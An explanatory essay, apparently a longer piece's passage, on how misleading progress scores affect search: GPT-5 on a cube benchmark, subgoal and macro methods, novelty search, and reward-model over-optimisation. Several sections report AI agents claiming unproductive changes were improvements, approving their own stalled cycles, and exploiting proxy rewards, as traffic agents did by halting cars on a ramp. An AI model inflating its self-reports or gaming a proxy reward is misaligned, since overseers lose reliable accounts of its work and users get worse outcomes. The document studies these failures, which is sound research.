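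On this account, the worst score is one that looks good for a long time. The layer score guided GPT-5's turns badly, but it was flat from early on. GPT-5 might have found it harder to give up a sticker count that climbed to 42 and then stopped. CubeBench's results don't support that prediction, since GPT-5 solved more cubes with the sticker score than with the layer score, but they don't show how long it kept using either score.

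The theory also separates two responses to failure. A person can look for another move of the same kind or widen the range of moves they consider. GPT-5's steps 3 to 5 resemble the first response, because it tried new ways to raise the same number. Step 8 is closer to the second. The resemblance is limited, because people solving the nine-dot puzzle have to discover that they can draw outside the square, while GPT-5 already knew about the white cross. Ormerod and MacGregor argue in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving* that prior knowledge and the search for progress both matter in such problems.

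People aren't especially good at noticing a plateau either. *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, a study of another insight puzzle, asked 67 people to press a button whenever they felt stuck. Those who used the button pressed it about as often while they were making measurable progress as when they were on a plateau. Feeling stuck also didn't reliably lead to a solution. Of the 43 people who failed, 34 pressed the button at least once, compared with 8 of the 24 who succeeded. Those who failed probably had longer to press it, which may explain some of this difference.

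### Loops that report progress without making any

An agent that has no outside measure of progress may not notice a stall. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a website's sign-up pages to get more people to sign up. A simulator, which the agent couldn't access, counted the sign-ups. They tested three ways of deciding whether to keep each change, with three runs of six changes for each way, or 54 changes in total. The agent claimed that all 54 were improvements, but in the simulator 56 per cent of them either made no difference to sign-ups or reduced them.

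When the loop relied on the agent's own verdict, it kept every change. Sign-ups rose from 33 to an average peak of 95, then fell to 77. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the next three, which included customer quotes, lowered them to 91. The later changes were as plausible as the earlier ones, so the agent couldn't tell from its own work that they were reducing sign-ups.

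A stronger model acting as a judge did somewhat better. It read the full pages and the changes but not the sign-up count. But 44 per cent of the changes it accepted made things worse, and it rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements. When Park and Choi gave the same judge a task whose requirements it could check on the page, it accepted no unproductive changes. Its errors on the first task came more from missing information than from lack of skill.

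The loop that used the simulator's count to decide what to keep averaged 113 sign-ups. A variant that told the agent only whether each change had been accepted averaged 110. There were only three runs of each, all with the same agent model, so small differences mean little. The sizes of all these effects also depend on how the simulator responds to each kind of change. Some of the third loop's advantage comes from its design, because it could never keep a harmful change.

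Park and Choi began this work after seeing an agent loop fail at a consumer web service, where it had run for about six weeks. The agent judged its own cycles by whether they produced a new analysis, and it approved all 57 that it evaluated while sign-ups, payments and other outside measures were zero or flat. It noticed the stagnation but carried on, because noticing it counted as a new analysis. When the operators tied approval to outside results, the next cycles moved from analysis to releasing changes. This is a single case without a control, but it is a clear example of an agent that recognises a failing strategy and has no incentive to leave it.

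GPT-5 was in a better position on the cube because its goal was a solved cube, it could check whether the cube was solved, and it couldn't inflate the layer score. The score was nearly useless for choosing the next turn, but 600 rounds with no net gain gave GPT-5 good reason to try something else.

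## When do subgoals or novelty beat a misleading score?

Subgoals help an agent with a misleading score when each one is close enough to find by search and the agent can reach the next without undoing the previous one. Novelty, a preference for states unlike those already seen, helps when there are few enough kinds of state for the agent to cover. A person or a training process still has to choose the subgoals or decide which states count as different.

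### Why subgoals make a search cheaper

A blind search with b moves at every state has to try about b^d sequences to find a solution of length d. If the agent knows k equally spaced subgoals along the way, the last being the solution itself, it can instead run k searches of length d/k, which try about k·b^(d/k) sequences in total.

If a cube has 12 possible moves at each turn and the solution is six turns long, a direct search covers 12^6 = 2,985,984 sequences. If the agent knows what the cube should look like after three turns, it needs two searches of 12^3 = 1,728 sequences each, or 3,456 in total.

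A subgoal can avoid most of the search even when it makes the solution longer. If each half takes four turns instead of three, the solution grows to eight turns, but the search covers only 2 × 12^4 = 41,472 sequences, 72 times fewer than the direct search for the six-turn solution. Subgoal methods therefore often find long solutions quickly.

Subgoals that are closer together need even less search, and six subgoals one turn apart would take only 72 sequences. But an agent that could recognise a state one turn nearer the goal would already have a perfect progress score. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, points out that the only known way to recognise such states on the cube was exhaustive search. A useful subgoal has to be both close and easy to recognise, like GPT-5's white cross.

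The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent, so that reaching one subgoal doesn't make the next harder to reach. In an earlier example, a program reached the subgoal of completing the bottom cross in two turns, but it was still three turns from solving the puzzle, the same distance as when it started.

### Subgoals that have to be undone

Korf calls a set of subgoals serializable if the agent can achieve them in some order without having to undo one. The General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell and Simon, relied on subgoals of this kind.

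Sometimes a better choice of subgoals is enough. To build a tower with block A on B and B on C, a program might put A on B first, then have to take A off again to move B onto C. Korf notes that adding a subgoal for the bottom block and building upward from there removes the conflict.

Nobody had found such a set of subgoals for the cube, apart from trivial ones such as the single subgoal of solving the whole cube. Every published method Korf knew of disturbed pieces already in place, at least temporarily, to place the remaining ones.

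Korf also checked whether a progress score could guide the search instead. The 2×2×2 cube has only 3,674,160 states, so a program could calculate each state's exact distance from the goal. The average was 8.76 moves and the maximum 11, counting a half turn as one move. Korf then tried four scores, including the number of pieces in the right position and orientation, and the number of neighbouring pairs correctly placed relative to each other.

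None of the four identified a group of states that was even one move closer to the goal than average. States whose scores were nearest to the goal's were further from it than average. One likely reason is that changing a few pieces while leaving the rest in place takes many turns.

Korf's result is consistent with the sticker score's good ranking of cubes one and two turns from solved. Korf averaged over every state with a given score, and almost all of those states are far from the goal. A score can work well in the last few turns and still be useless for reaching them.

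### How macro-operators solve the cube

Korf's solution was to replace single moves with macro-operators, or macros, which are sequences of moves that the program treats as one. A macro can break earlier subgoals along the way, but by the end it restores them all and achieves one more.

*A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (Korf, 1982) describes a program that uses a table of macros. Each column is for one piece of the cube, and each row is for a place where that piece might be. The program finds the first piece, looks up the macro for its current position and applies it. It then does the same for the second piece, whose macros all leave the first one in place. After one pass through the columns, the cube is solved without any search.

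The table covers all 4.3 × 10^19 states with only 238 macros. An edge piece can be in any of 12 places and two orientations, so the first edge piece needs 23 macros, one for each arrangement except the correct one. The next needs 21, because one place is already taken. The table stays small because the numbers of macros add up from column to column, while the numbers of possible arrangements multiply.

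The program still has to search for the macros, but only once. If two sequences send the same pieces to the same places, doing the first and then reversing the second returns those pieces to where they started while moving others. This let the program find macros of up to 11 moves by searching only half as deep. It built the longest macros, of up to 16 moves, by joining shorter ones. The table took about 15 minutes to build on a computer of the time.

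The solutions averaged 90 moves, fewer than most people need but several times the minimum. In the worst case, a solution's length can reach the number of subgoals times the length of the hardest cube's shortest solution.

The method requires a property that *A Formal Framework for Speedup Learning from Problems and Solutions*, following Korf, calls serial decomposability. The effect of a move on one part of the puzzle must depend only on that part and the parts placed before it. A quarter turn of the cube moves a piece to a position that depends only on where that piece was, so the program can solve the pieces in any order. In a sliding puzzle, a move's effect on a tile also depends on the position of the gap, so the program has to place the gap first.

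Macros can also make a poor score more useful. *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects* (2020) notes that a quarter turn changes 20 of the 48 movable stickers on a Rubik's Cube. Counting correct stickers works better when each action changes only a few stickers, so the paper's program looks for macros that leave most of the cube as it was.

The layer method that Gao and colleagues turned into a score also relies on macros, so their score would suit a program that treats each standard sequence as a single move.

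### Programs that learn their own subgoals

A person had to give Korf's program the plan of solving one piece at a time. Later programs learned subgoals from examples. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues, 2021) introduced kSubS, in which a neural network predicts, from a puzzle state, the state k moves further along a path to a solution.

For the cube, k was 4. The program takes the most promising state on its list, and the network proposes up to three subgoals. A second network tries to reach each one within seven moves, and the program discards any that this network can't reach. A third network estimates how far the remaining subgoals are from the goal, and the program adds them to the list.

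Czechowski and colleagues trained these networks on sequences of 30 random turns from a solved cube, played in reverse. kSubS solved nearly every test cube, while a best-first search using single moves solved fewer than 10 per cent.

Czechowski and colleagues suggest this happens partly because subgoals let the search jump over errors in the distance estimate. Suppose each move toward the goal should improve the estimate by 1, but each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3. A searcher comparing two neighbouring states on the route will rank them correctly about 59 per cent of the time. If the states are four moves apart, this rises to about 83 per cent, because the real difference is four times as large while the typical error stays the same.

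They found the same effect in a large artificial grid, where they could control the error. When the error had a standard deviation of 10, best-first search reached the goal in 14 per cent of attempts and kSubS in all of them. At a standard deviation of 20, best-first search succeeded in 0.6 per cent and kSubS in 98.3 per cent. But in this test they guaranteed that the subgoals on offer always included a good one, which a learned network can't guarantee.

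Predictions become less reliable the further ahead a subgoal is. Adaptive Subgoal Search (AdaSubS), introduced in *Fast and Precise* (Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues, 2022), therefore uses several networks that propose subgoals at different distances. On the cube, these were four, three and two moves ahead. The program tries the longest subgoals first and shorter ones only when it gets stuck. Another network quickly rejects subgoals that look unreachable.

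These are the percentages of cubes solved within two limits on the number of states visited:

| Method | 400 states | 6,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Best-first search with single moves | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| kSubS | 28.8 | 98.6 |
| Strongest-first | 33.4 | 99.0 |
| Longest-first (AdaSubS) | 58.0 | 99.2 |

The two adaptive methods in the table use the same networks but differ in what they do when progress stops. Strongest-first stays with the state with the best estimate and tries shorter subgoals from it. Longest-first tries long subgoals from all the other states before trying shorter ones anywhere. Zawalski and colleagues think that strongest-first wastes effort in areas where the estimates are falsely high. If so, an agent stuck at a high-scoring state may do better to try other states before searching more closely around that one.

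### When learned subgoals help

The advantage of subgoal methods is smaller under fairer conditions. Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, gave subgoal methods and single-move methods the same distance estimates and counted every state each one visited. The subgoal methods did much better when the networks were trained on cube solutions from four solvers, but the gap disappeared when all the solutions came from one solver.

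Training on the mixed solutions produced a misleading score. Two of the solvers build the cube in layers and take about 100 to 200 moves. A third, a computer algorithm, takes 20 to 40. The remaining solutions are random scrambles played backward. The network learned to predict a long solution whenever layers were forming. A fully scrambled cube doesn't indicate which kind of solution will follow, and for those cubes the network often predicted a much shorter one.

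The estimated distance would therefore increase for about 30 moves along the layered route. Single-move searches usually stopped before passing this stretch, but five subgoals of six moves each could cross it. After training only on the simplest layered method, best-first search matched AdaSubS.

This also casts doubt on the original cube result. Czechowski and colleagues trained only on random scrambles and found that subgoal search far outperformed single-move search. In the 2024 experiments, single-move searches trained on the same kind of data kept up with subgoal search. Their performance depended heavily on a setting that controls which moves they consider, so the 2021 comparison probably exaggerated the benefit of subgoals by using a weak single-move search.

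Subgoals kept a clear advantage in other tests. AdaSubS solved almost as many problems after the 2024 team added large random errors to the distance estimates, while the success rate of best-first search fell as low as zero. When the team made 100 copies of every cube move available, the success rates of single-move methods fell below 35 per cent, but those of subgoal methods barely changed. Single-move methods consider only the few moves they rate highest, and these could now all be copies of the same turn.

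A misplaced box can make a *Sokoban* puzzle impossible to solve. Dead ends made up 18.5 per cent of the states that best-first search visited, compared with 8.9 per cent for AdaSubS.

These results don't show that subgoal methods work without guidance. AdaSubS tolerated poor estimates because its other networks had learned from hundreds of thousands of solutions what progress looks like. Such networks can also fail. On unfamiliar *Sokoban* boards, kSubS did badly when its subgoals were twice as far ahead, because it was less likely to predict states it could reach.

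### Learning subgoals without solved examples

Most of these programs need solutions to learn from, which is a problem when nobody can solve the puzzle yet. *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) describes a method that also learns from failed searches.

When a search runs out of time, the program maps the states it visited and groups those that are closely connected. It then picks two states from neighbouring groups and trains its networks to propose the second as a subgoal from the first and to find the moves between them. Although the search failed to solve the puzzle, it found a route between those two states.

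The program also uses subgoals more cautiously than kSubS does. Subgoals change the probability it gives to each move, but it still searches move by move and never rules anything out. A bad subgoal can slow the search, but with enough time the program will find a solution if one exists.

Tuero and colleagues gave each method up to 16 hours to learn from 10,000 difficult problems in *CraftWorld*, a grid game about gathering materials and making tools. Their main search method solved 9,985 of the problems with subgoals and 54 without them.

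In *CraftWorld*, subgoals still worked best alongside a distance estimate. A second search method that used the same kind of subgoals without the estimate solved only nine problems in training. It later solved all 100 test problems with a much larger search limit, but it examined about 129 times as many states as the first method.

In *Sokoban*, the new method learned more slowly at first than the same search without subgoals. Tuero and colleagues suspect that grouping the states didn't reveal any useful structure there. They did not test the cube.

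A better score can also make subgoals unnecessary. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) describes a program that learns to compare states and then moves greedily toward the goal. Without search, it solved every test cube within 6,000 moves, averaging about 400. Adding search reduced the number it solved. Along the way, it seemed to assemble small blocks of matching pieces, as human solvers do, although nobody had given it those blocks as subgoals.

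This is strong evidence that useful scores exist for the cube. Korf had found none in 1985 and suspected that any that existed would be complex. A learned score can now guide even a greedy search to the goal, if the number of moves doesn't matter.

### How subgoals mislead

A wrong subgoal can do more damage than a poor score because the agent may spend many moves on it before finding out it is wrong. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) measured this using *TextCraft*, a text game based on *Minecraft* in which the agent must gather materials and make items in the right order.

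In one study, researchers showed a language model 50 example runs and had it write a program that splits any run into subgoals. For instance, the subgoals for making a birch trapdoor are to have one birch log, then six birch planks, then the trapdoor. The researchers then trained one small network to propose subgoals and another to carry them out.

To test how much the content of the subgoals mattered, the researchers replaced some item names with others. The replacements stayed the same throughout training and testing, and a subgoal counted as complete only when the agent had the items named in that subgoal.

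| Subgoals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.58 |
| From the language model | 0.56 |
| None | 0.28 |
| Written by people, followed in a fixed sequence | 0.24 |
| From the language model, 25 per cent of names replaced | 0.09 |
| From the language model, all names replaced | 0.02 |

With a quarter of the names replaced, the agent did much worse than it did with no subgoals, partly because it usually has to achieve several subgoals in a row to finish. If an agent needs all three of its subgoals and achieves each with probability 0.9, it will finish 73 per cent of the time. If that probability drops to 0.5, it will finish only about 12 per cent of the time.

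The evidence suggests that vague subgoals are less helpful than precise ones and that wrong subgoals can be worse than none. Lu and colleagues conclude that vague subgoals do little harm as long as they point in the right direction, which fits the small gap between the first two rows. But they also tried leaving out the quantities, so that any number of planks would do, and they describe a clear decline in success as the subgoals became vaguer.

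The fourth row shows that good subgoals are not enough either. The agent received a sequence of subgoals from a successful run, but it couldn't change the plan if it failed at one step. Its success rate was about the same as with no subgoals. When the first network could learn to propose something else after a failure, the rate rose to 0.58.

This may also explain why kSubS worked despite some bad subgoals. On small *Sokoban* boards, 17 per cent of its subgoals led further from the solution and another 5 per cent led to dead ends. But kSubS kept a list of alternatives, so it could abandon a bad subgoal and continue from another state.

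### Searching for novelty instead of progress

An agent can also ignore a misleading score. Researchers in evolutionary computing call a problem deceptive if following the score leads away from the solution. The sticker trap described earlier is a small example, because the only turn that raises the score takes the cube from three turns away from solved to four.

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which rewards a program for doing something different from what earlier programs did. They tested it by evolving neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The ordinary version favoured networks whose robots finished close to the exit, while the novelty version favoured those whose robots finished far from where others had, measured by the average distance to the nearest finishing points among current robots and an archive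 of past ones.

The harder maze had dead ends that were close to the exit but walled off from it. The right route first led away from the exit. Novelty search found a solution in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness to the exit worked in only three. In an easier maze, both methods usually succeeded, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

Novelty search worked partly because the maze was small and enclosed. Once robots had ended their runs in most of the places they could reach, they could end somewhere new only by going further along the route. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could also reach new places by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit.

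The designers had also decided that only a robot's finishing point counted, so the search treated two robots that took different routes to the same place as the same. This was a good choice for a maze, but an equivalent for the cube is harder to find. If every arrangement of stickers counts as new, an agent can keep producing new states without getting closer to a solution, as GPT-5 did with its random shakes.

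Describing states more coarsely makes the search manageable but may discard the solution. Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems* describes a blind search that keeps a state only if it makes some fact true for the first time. The cube has 48 movable sticker positions and six colours, which gives 288 facts of the form "this position is red". The starting state makes 48 of them true, and each new state must add at least one of the other 240, so the search can keep at most 241 states, including the start.

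The search can instead look for new pairs of facts, which raises the limit to just under 40,000. That is still tiny compared with the 77 million states exactly eight turns from solved. The method is fast because it discards so many states, but on the cube it isn't guaranteed to keep a route to the solution.

Lipovetzky and Geffner show that this kind of search is guaranteed to solve many standard planning problems with little computation when the goal is a single fact. They split larger goals into subgoals and use the same search to achieve each in turn. On the cube, this approach runs into Korf's difficulty again, because achieving later facts usually requires undoing earlier ones.

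### Returning to earlier states

Novelty can also fail because the agent loses track of where it found something new. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) deals with this by keeping an archive of visited states. It picks a state from the archive, returns to it, explores from there with random actions and adds any new kinds of state it finds. If it finds a better way to reach a kind of state already in the archive, it replaces the old record.

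Go-Explore returns to a state it has already reached before exploring further, because an agent that explores at random from the beginning every time is unlikely to repeat a long, difficult sequence of actions. It returns by either restoring a saved copy of the game or replaying the recorded actions. To decide which states are alike, it shrinks each screen image until small differences disappear.

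Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player can go a long time without earning points. The method averaged more than 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best result.

An archive would have let GPT-5's hill climber return to its starting cube, three turns from solved, and try a deeper search from there.

Besides seeking novelty, Go-Explore keeps the best-scoring or shortest route to each kind of state. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), uses the same principle. It divides possible solutions into a grid according to their features and keeps the best one found in each cell. This responds to the objection that novelty fails in very large spaces. The score decides which of several similar solutions to keep, but a high-scoring solution can't displace one of a different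 kind.

A poor choice of cells can still make an archive discard a useful state. Suppose an archive for the sticker trap has one cell for each number of correct stickers. It will keep both the starting cube, with 38 correct, and the trap, with 42, so the search can always go back. But the path to the solution passes through another cube with 42 correct stickers, which is one turn from solved. That cube belongs in the same cell as the trap. If the archive keeps only the state with the shortest route from the start in each cell, it will keep the trap, because the trap is one turn from the start and the other cube is two.

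### Novelty in program search with language models

Systems that use language models to write programs have adopted these ideas, because a model shown only its highest-scoring program tends to produce small variations on it. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, which develops several separate populations of programs. FunSearch regularly deletes the weaker half of the populations and restarts each with a good program from a surviving population. Between these resets, an unusual approach has time to improve without competing against the best program overall.

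AlphaEvolve, the system behind the mathematical searches described earlier, combines separate populations with an archive based on MAP-Elites. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) also checks whether a new program is too similar to existing ones, and can reject it before testing it. These systems differ in many ways, so their results don't show how much of their success comes from variety.

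*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) is closer to the cube problem. A language model chooses which archived state to return to, which action to try and whether a new state is interesting enough to keep. One test was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The system solved every problem and reached that success rate about 70 per cent faster than the best conventional graph search in the comparison.

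Using a language model in this way avoids having to define novelty in advance, which is the hardest part of applying novelty to a puzzle like the cube. But the search then depends on the model's judgement. *Cube Bench* found that most of the models it tested could barely tell whether a turn brought the cube closer to solved, so they might also struggle to choose which positions to keep.

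## Does a stronger searcher lose more to an imperfect score?

A wider search is more likely to run into an imperfect score's errors, so it can end with a worse result than a narrow one when some of those errors are large or systematic. But a strong agent may propose better candidates, which makes the same errors less harmful, and it may notice that the score has failed. Most experiments either vary one of these abilities or vary several together.

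### When the score rises and the result doesn't

On the cube, the layer score stayed flat, so GPT-5 could see that its search had stalled. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the real result stops improving or gets worse, so an agent that looks only at the score can't tell that anything is wrong. Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

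Best-of-n sampling is the simplest search that can go wrong in this way. A model produces n answers, a scorer rates them, and the program returns the one with the highest rating. Raising n strengthens the search without changing the model or the scorer.

### Picking the best of 100 noisy scores

Suppose each candidate has a true value V and a score S = V + Z, where V and the error Z are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55.

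V and Z have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The winner's true value therefore averages about 1.77. The same calculation works for other numbers of candidates:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
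| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the search grows, the score overstates the winner's true value by more, but that true value also keeps rising. Sampling more still helps, even though the result is worse than its score suggests, so a widening gap between score and true value is not enough to show that extra search does harm.

This result depends on the errors being normal. Very large normal errors are so rare that a high score usually comes from a fairly good candidate with a fairly large error in its favor. When errors are heavy-tailed, huge ones are much more common, so an extreme score usually belongs to an ordinary candidate with a huge error. If the tail is heavy enough, the winner's expected true value falls back toward 0 as n grows, and the search does no better than picking at random.

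For example, suppose a scorer is exact for 99 candidates in 100 and adds an error of 10 to 1,000 points to the rest, regardless of their quality. With 10 candidates, the winner's true value averages about 1.39, because usually none of the candidates has an error. With 100, the chance that none has an error is only 37 per cent, and the average drops to 0.92. With 1,000, the average is close to 0.

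Scoring errors unrelated to a candidate's quality can cancel the gain from searching, but they can't make the result worse than a random pick. The result can be worse than random only if the scorer overrates bad candidates in particular.

### The reward-model curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check the results.

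The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. With best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and still only 10.0 for 60,000. The researchers chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

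According to this formula, the gain falls to zero at twice the value of d where it peaks, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. If best-of-n did best with 100 candidates, it would take about five million to lose the whole gain.

Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxies and more training data gave better results with both methods.

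Normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because the true value would then always rise with the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the main cause was that optimisation led to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

Later work supports the general pattern but limits how far it extends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, although a quadratic in d fits about as well. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, the true reward in best-of-n either keeps moving in one direction or changes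 direction exactly once. They call reward hacking inevitable, but their theorem also allows the true reward to keep improving as the search grows, so whether it falls depends on the scorer.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter judge and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain is at most proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further search does not raise this limit because the comparisons provide no more information.

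In the experiments, the best result from up to 8,192 candidates did grow roughly as √log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the growth was clearly slow. If the gain is proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data increases it by only about 40 per cent.

### More capable agents trained on the wrong reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of varying capability on nine proxy rewards, in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood-sugar control, and in the Atari game *Riverraid*. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, larger networks led to lower true reward, and in four of those the drop was abrupt.

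In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Agents with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because cars were stuck on the ramp.

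Longer training, finer control over a car's acceleration and better information about infections, each tested in one simulation, also reduced the true reward, though better information did so only slightly. In *Riverraid*, larger networks did no harm but longer training eventually did, so the effect can depend on which kind of capability is increased.

In most cases the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated, even for agents that scored badly on the true reward. A proxy can correlate with the true reward across most of an agent's behavior and still be highest for behavior that does not maximize it.

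These agents learned from the proxy alone. The experiments are good evidence that stronger optimisation can produce worse behaviour, but we can infer little from them about an agent that is given the real goal and receives the score only as advice.

### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

Mathematics is a useful test because solutions have many steps and a scorer can rate them before they are finished. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares two ways of using a language model. In repeated sampling, the model writes complete solutions independently. In guided beam search, a scorer rates partial solutions after every step, and the model continues only the few with the highest scores.

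The experiments used two 7-billion-parameter language models, school and competition problems, and two kinds of learned scorer. One estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was right.

Guided search did better when each method produced one solution, but repeated sampling overtook it as the number grew. These are the differences in coverage, in percentage points, for one of the models on competition problems with the first kind of scorer. Positive numbers favour guided search:

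| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with none in the training data | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Guided search fell behind even though the comparison favored it. It generated eight candidates for every one it kept at each step, and it produced far more text for each finished solution.

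Part of the reason may be that solutions from a beam search often share their early steps, so 32 of them are less varied than 32 independent attempts. But the scorer also caused failures directly. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches guided by the first scorer, the program at some step had at least one workable partial solution and kept none.

Coverage is the right measure for a task like the cube, where a goal test can identify a correct solution. In ordinary mathematics problems, the final answer has to be chosen some other way. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared search methods by the accuracy of the chosen answers on 23 sets of problems. Taking the best-rated of eight complete solutions gave an average accuracy of 72.7 per cent. The best tree search reached 71.9 per cent and used more computation.

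At least one of the eight solutions was correct on 79.8 per cent of problems, so when the scorer chose a wrong answer, the model had often found the right one. The scores were also less informative earlier in a solution. Their correlation with a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Tree search relies on those early scores, while best-of-n can ignore them.

Greedy best-first search did worst, at 46.0 per cent. It stopped at the first finished answer it reached, and without a goal test it couldn't reject a wrong answer and keep searching. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one language model and one scorer, so other pairs may do better.

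### How a scorer prunes the correct path

A partial solution is viable if it can still lead to the right answer. Suppose a program keeps only the highest-scoring candidate at each step. Viable candidates score two points higher on average, and every score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of keeping a viable candidate depends on how many there are:

| Viable candidates | All candidates | Chance of keeping a viable one |
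|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 71% |
| 8 | 64 | 93% |
| 1 | 64 | 38% |

Extra candidates help when some of them are viable. If all of them are wrong, they only increase the chance that the scorer overrates one.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, derived a general lower bound on this risk. The bound increases when the model proposes few viable steps, so the same scorer harms a weak model more than a strong one. This weakens the case for using a scorer to make up for a weak model.

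The risk also grows over a long solution. A program with a 95 per cent chance of keeping a viable path at each step has only a 60 per cent chance of still having one after ten steps. Keeping several candidates makes the program less likely to lose every viable path, but a beam search can't recover a path it has discarded.

Independent normal errors don't fully explain the results of the mathematics experiments. When Yu, Li and Wang increased the number of candidates for the first step to as many as 256, selection improved slightly, levelled off or got worse. It should have improved as it does between the first two rows of the table, because all the candidates came from the same model and the share of viable ones should have stayed about the same. The scorers probably made larger or more systematic errors, such as overrating a whole group of similar wrong steps.

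A score with no random error can also make a search prune the right path. In the sticker trap on the cube, the count has to fall twice before the cube is solved. A beam search that keeps too few states will drop that route every time.

### Can a search protect itself from its scorer?

Most proposed corrections make the search depend less on the highest score. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalized unfamiliar answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. A large prediction error suggests that an answer is unusual, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

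They tested it with a small language model and up to 512 candidates per problem. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented much of the fall. But on the last two benchmarks, the program did better when it ignored the reward model's rating and chose the most typical answer. The rating did more harm than good there, and combining it with a better signal reduced the harm without removing it. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K, so its success on the other two benchmarks is encouraging.

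An earlier method, from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), keeps the overall distribution of selected answers close to the model's usual one. Yu, Wu and Block argue that this is too cautious, because it also makes the method less likely to select unusual answers that really are better.

Another approach is to choose at random while favouring high scores. When Yu, Li and Wang did this in their mathematics searches, the share of steps at which the program kept a viable path rose by 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points. The largest gains came on problems unlike the training data, where the scorer was least reliable. Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to tune the amount of randomness, but it needs some examples whose true reward is known.

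Joo and Klabjan instead keep a varied set of high-scoring partial solutions, so that solutions sharing one error are less likely to fill the beam. With the larger of their two budgets, accuracy on MATH-500 was higher than with ordinary guided search, rising from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent for one model and from 66.4 to 70.2 for another. They also report average improvements of 17 to 35 per cent, but these are relative gains, so a rise from 4.4 to 8.9 per cent on one competition counts as an improvement of about 100 per cent. The averages depend heavily on that competition and one other, each with only 30 problems.

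### Does capability make a bad score worse?

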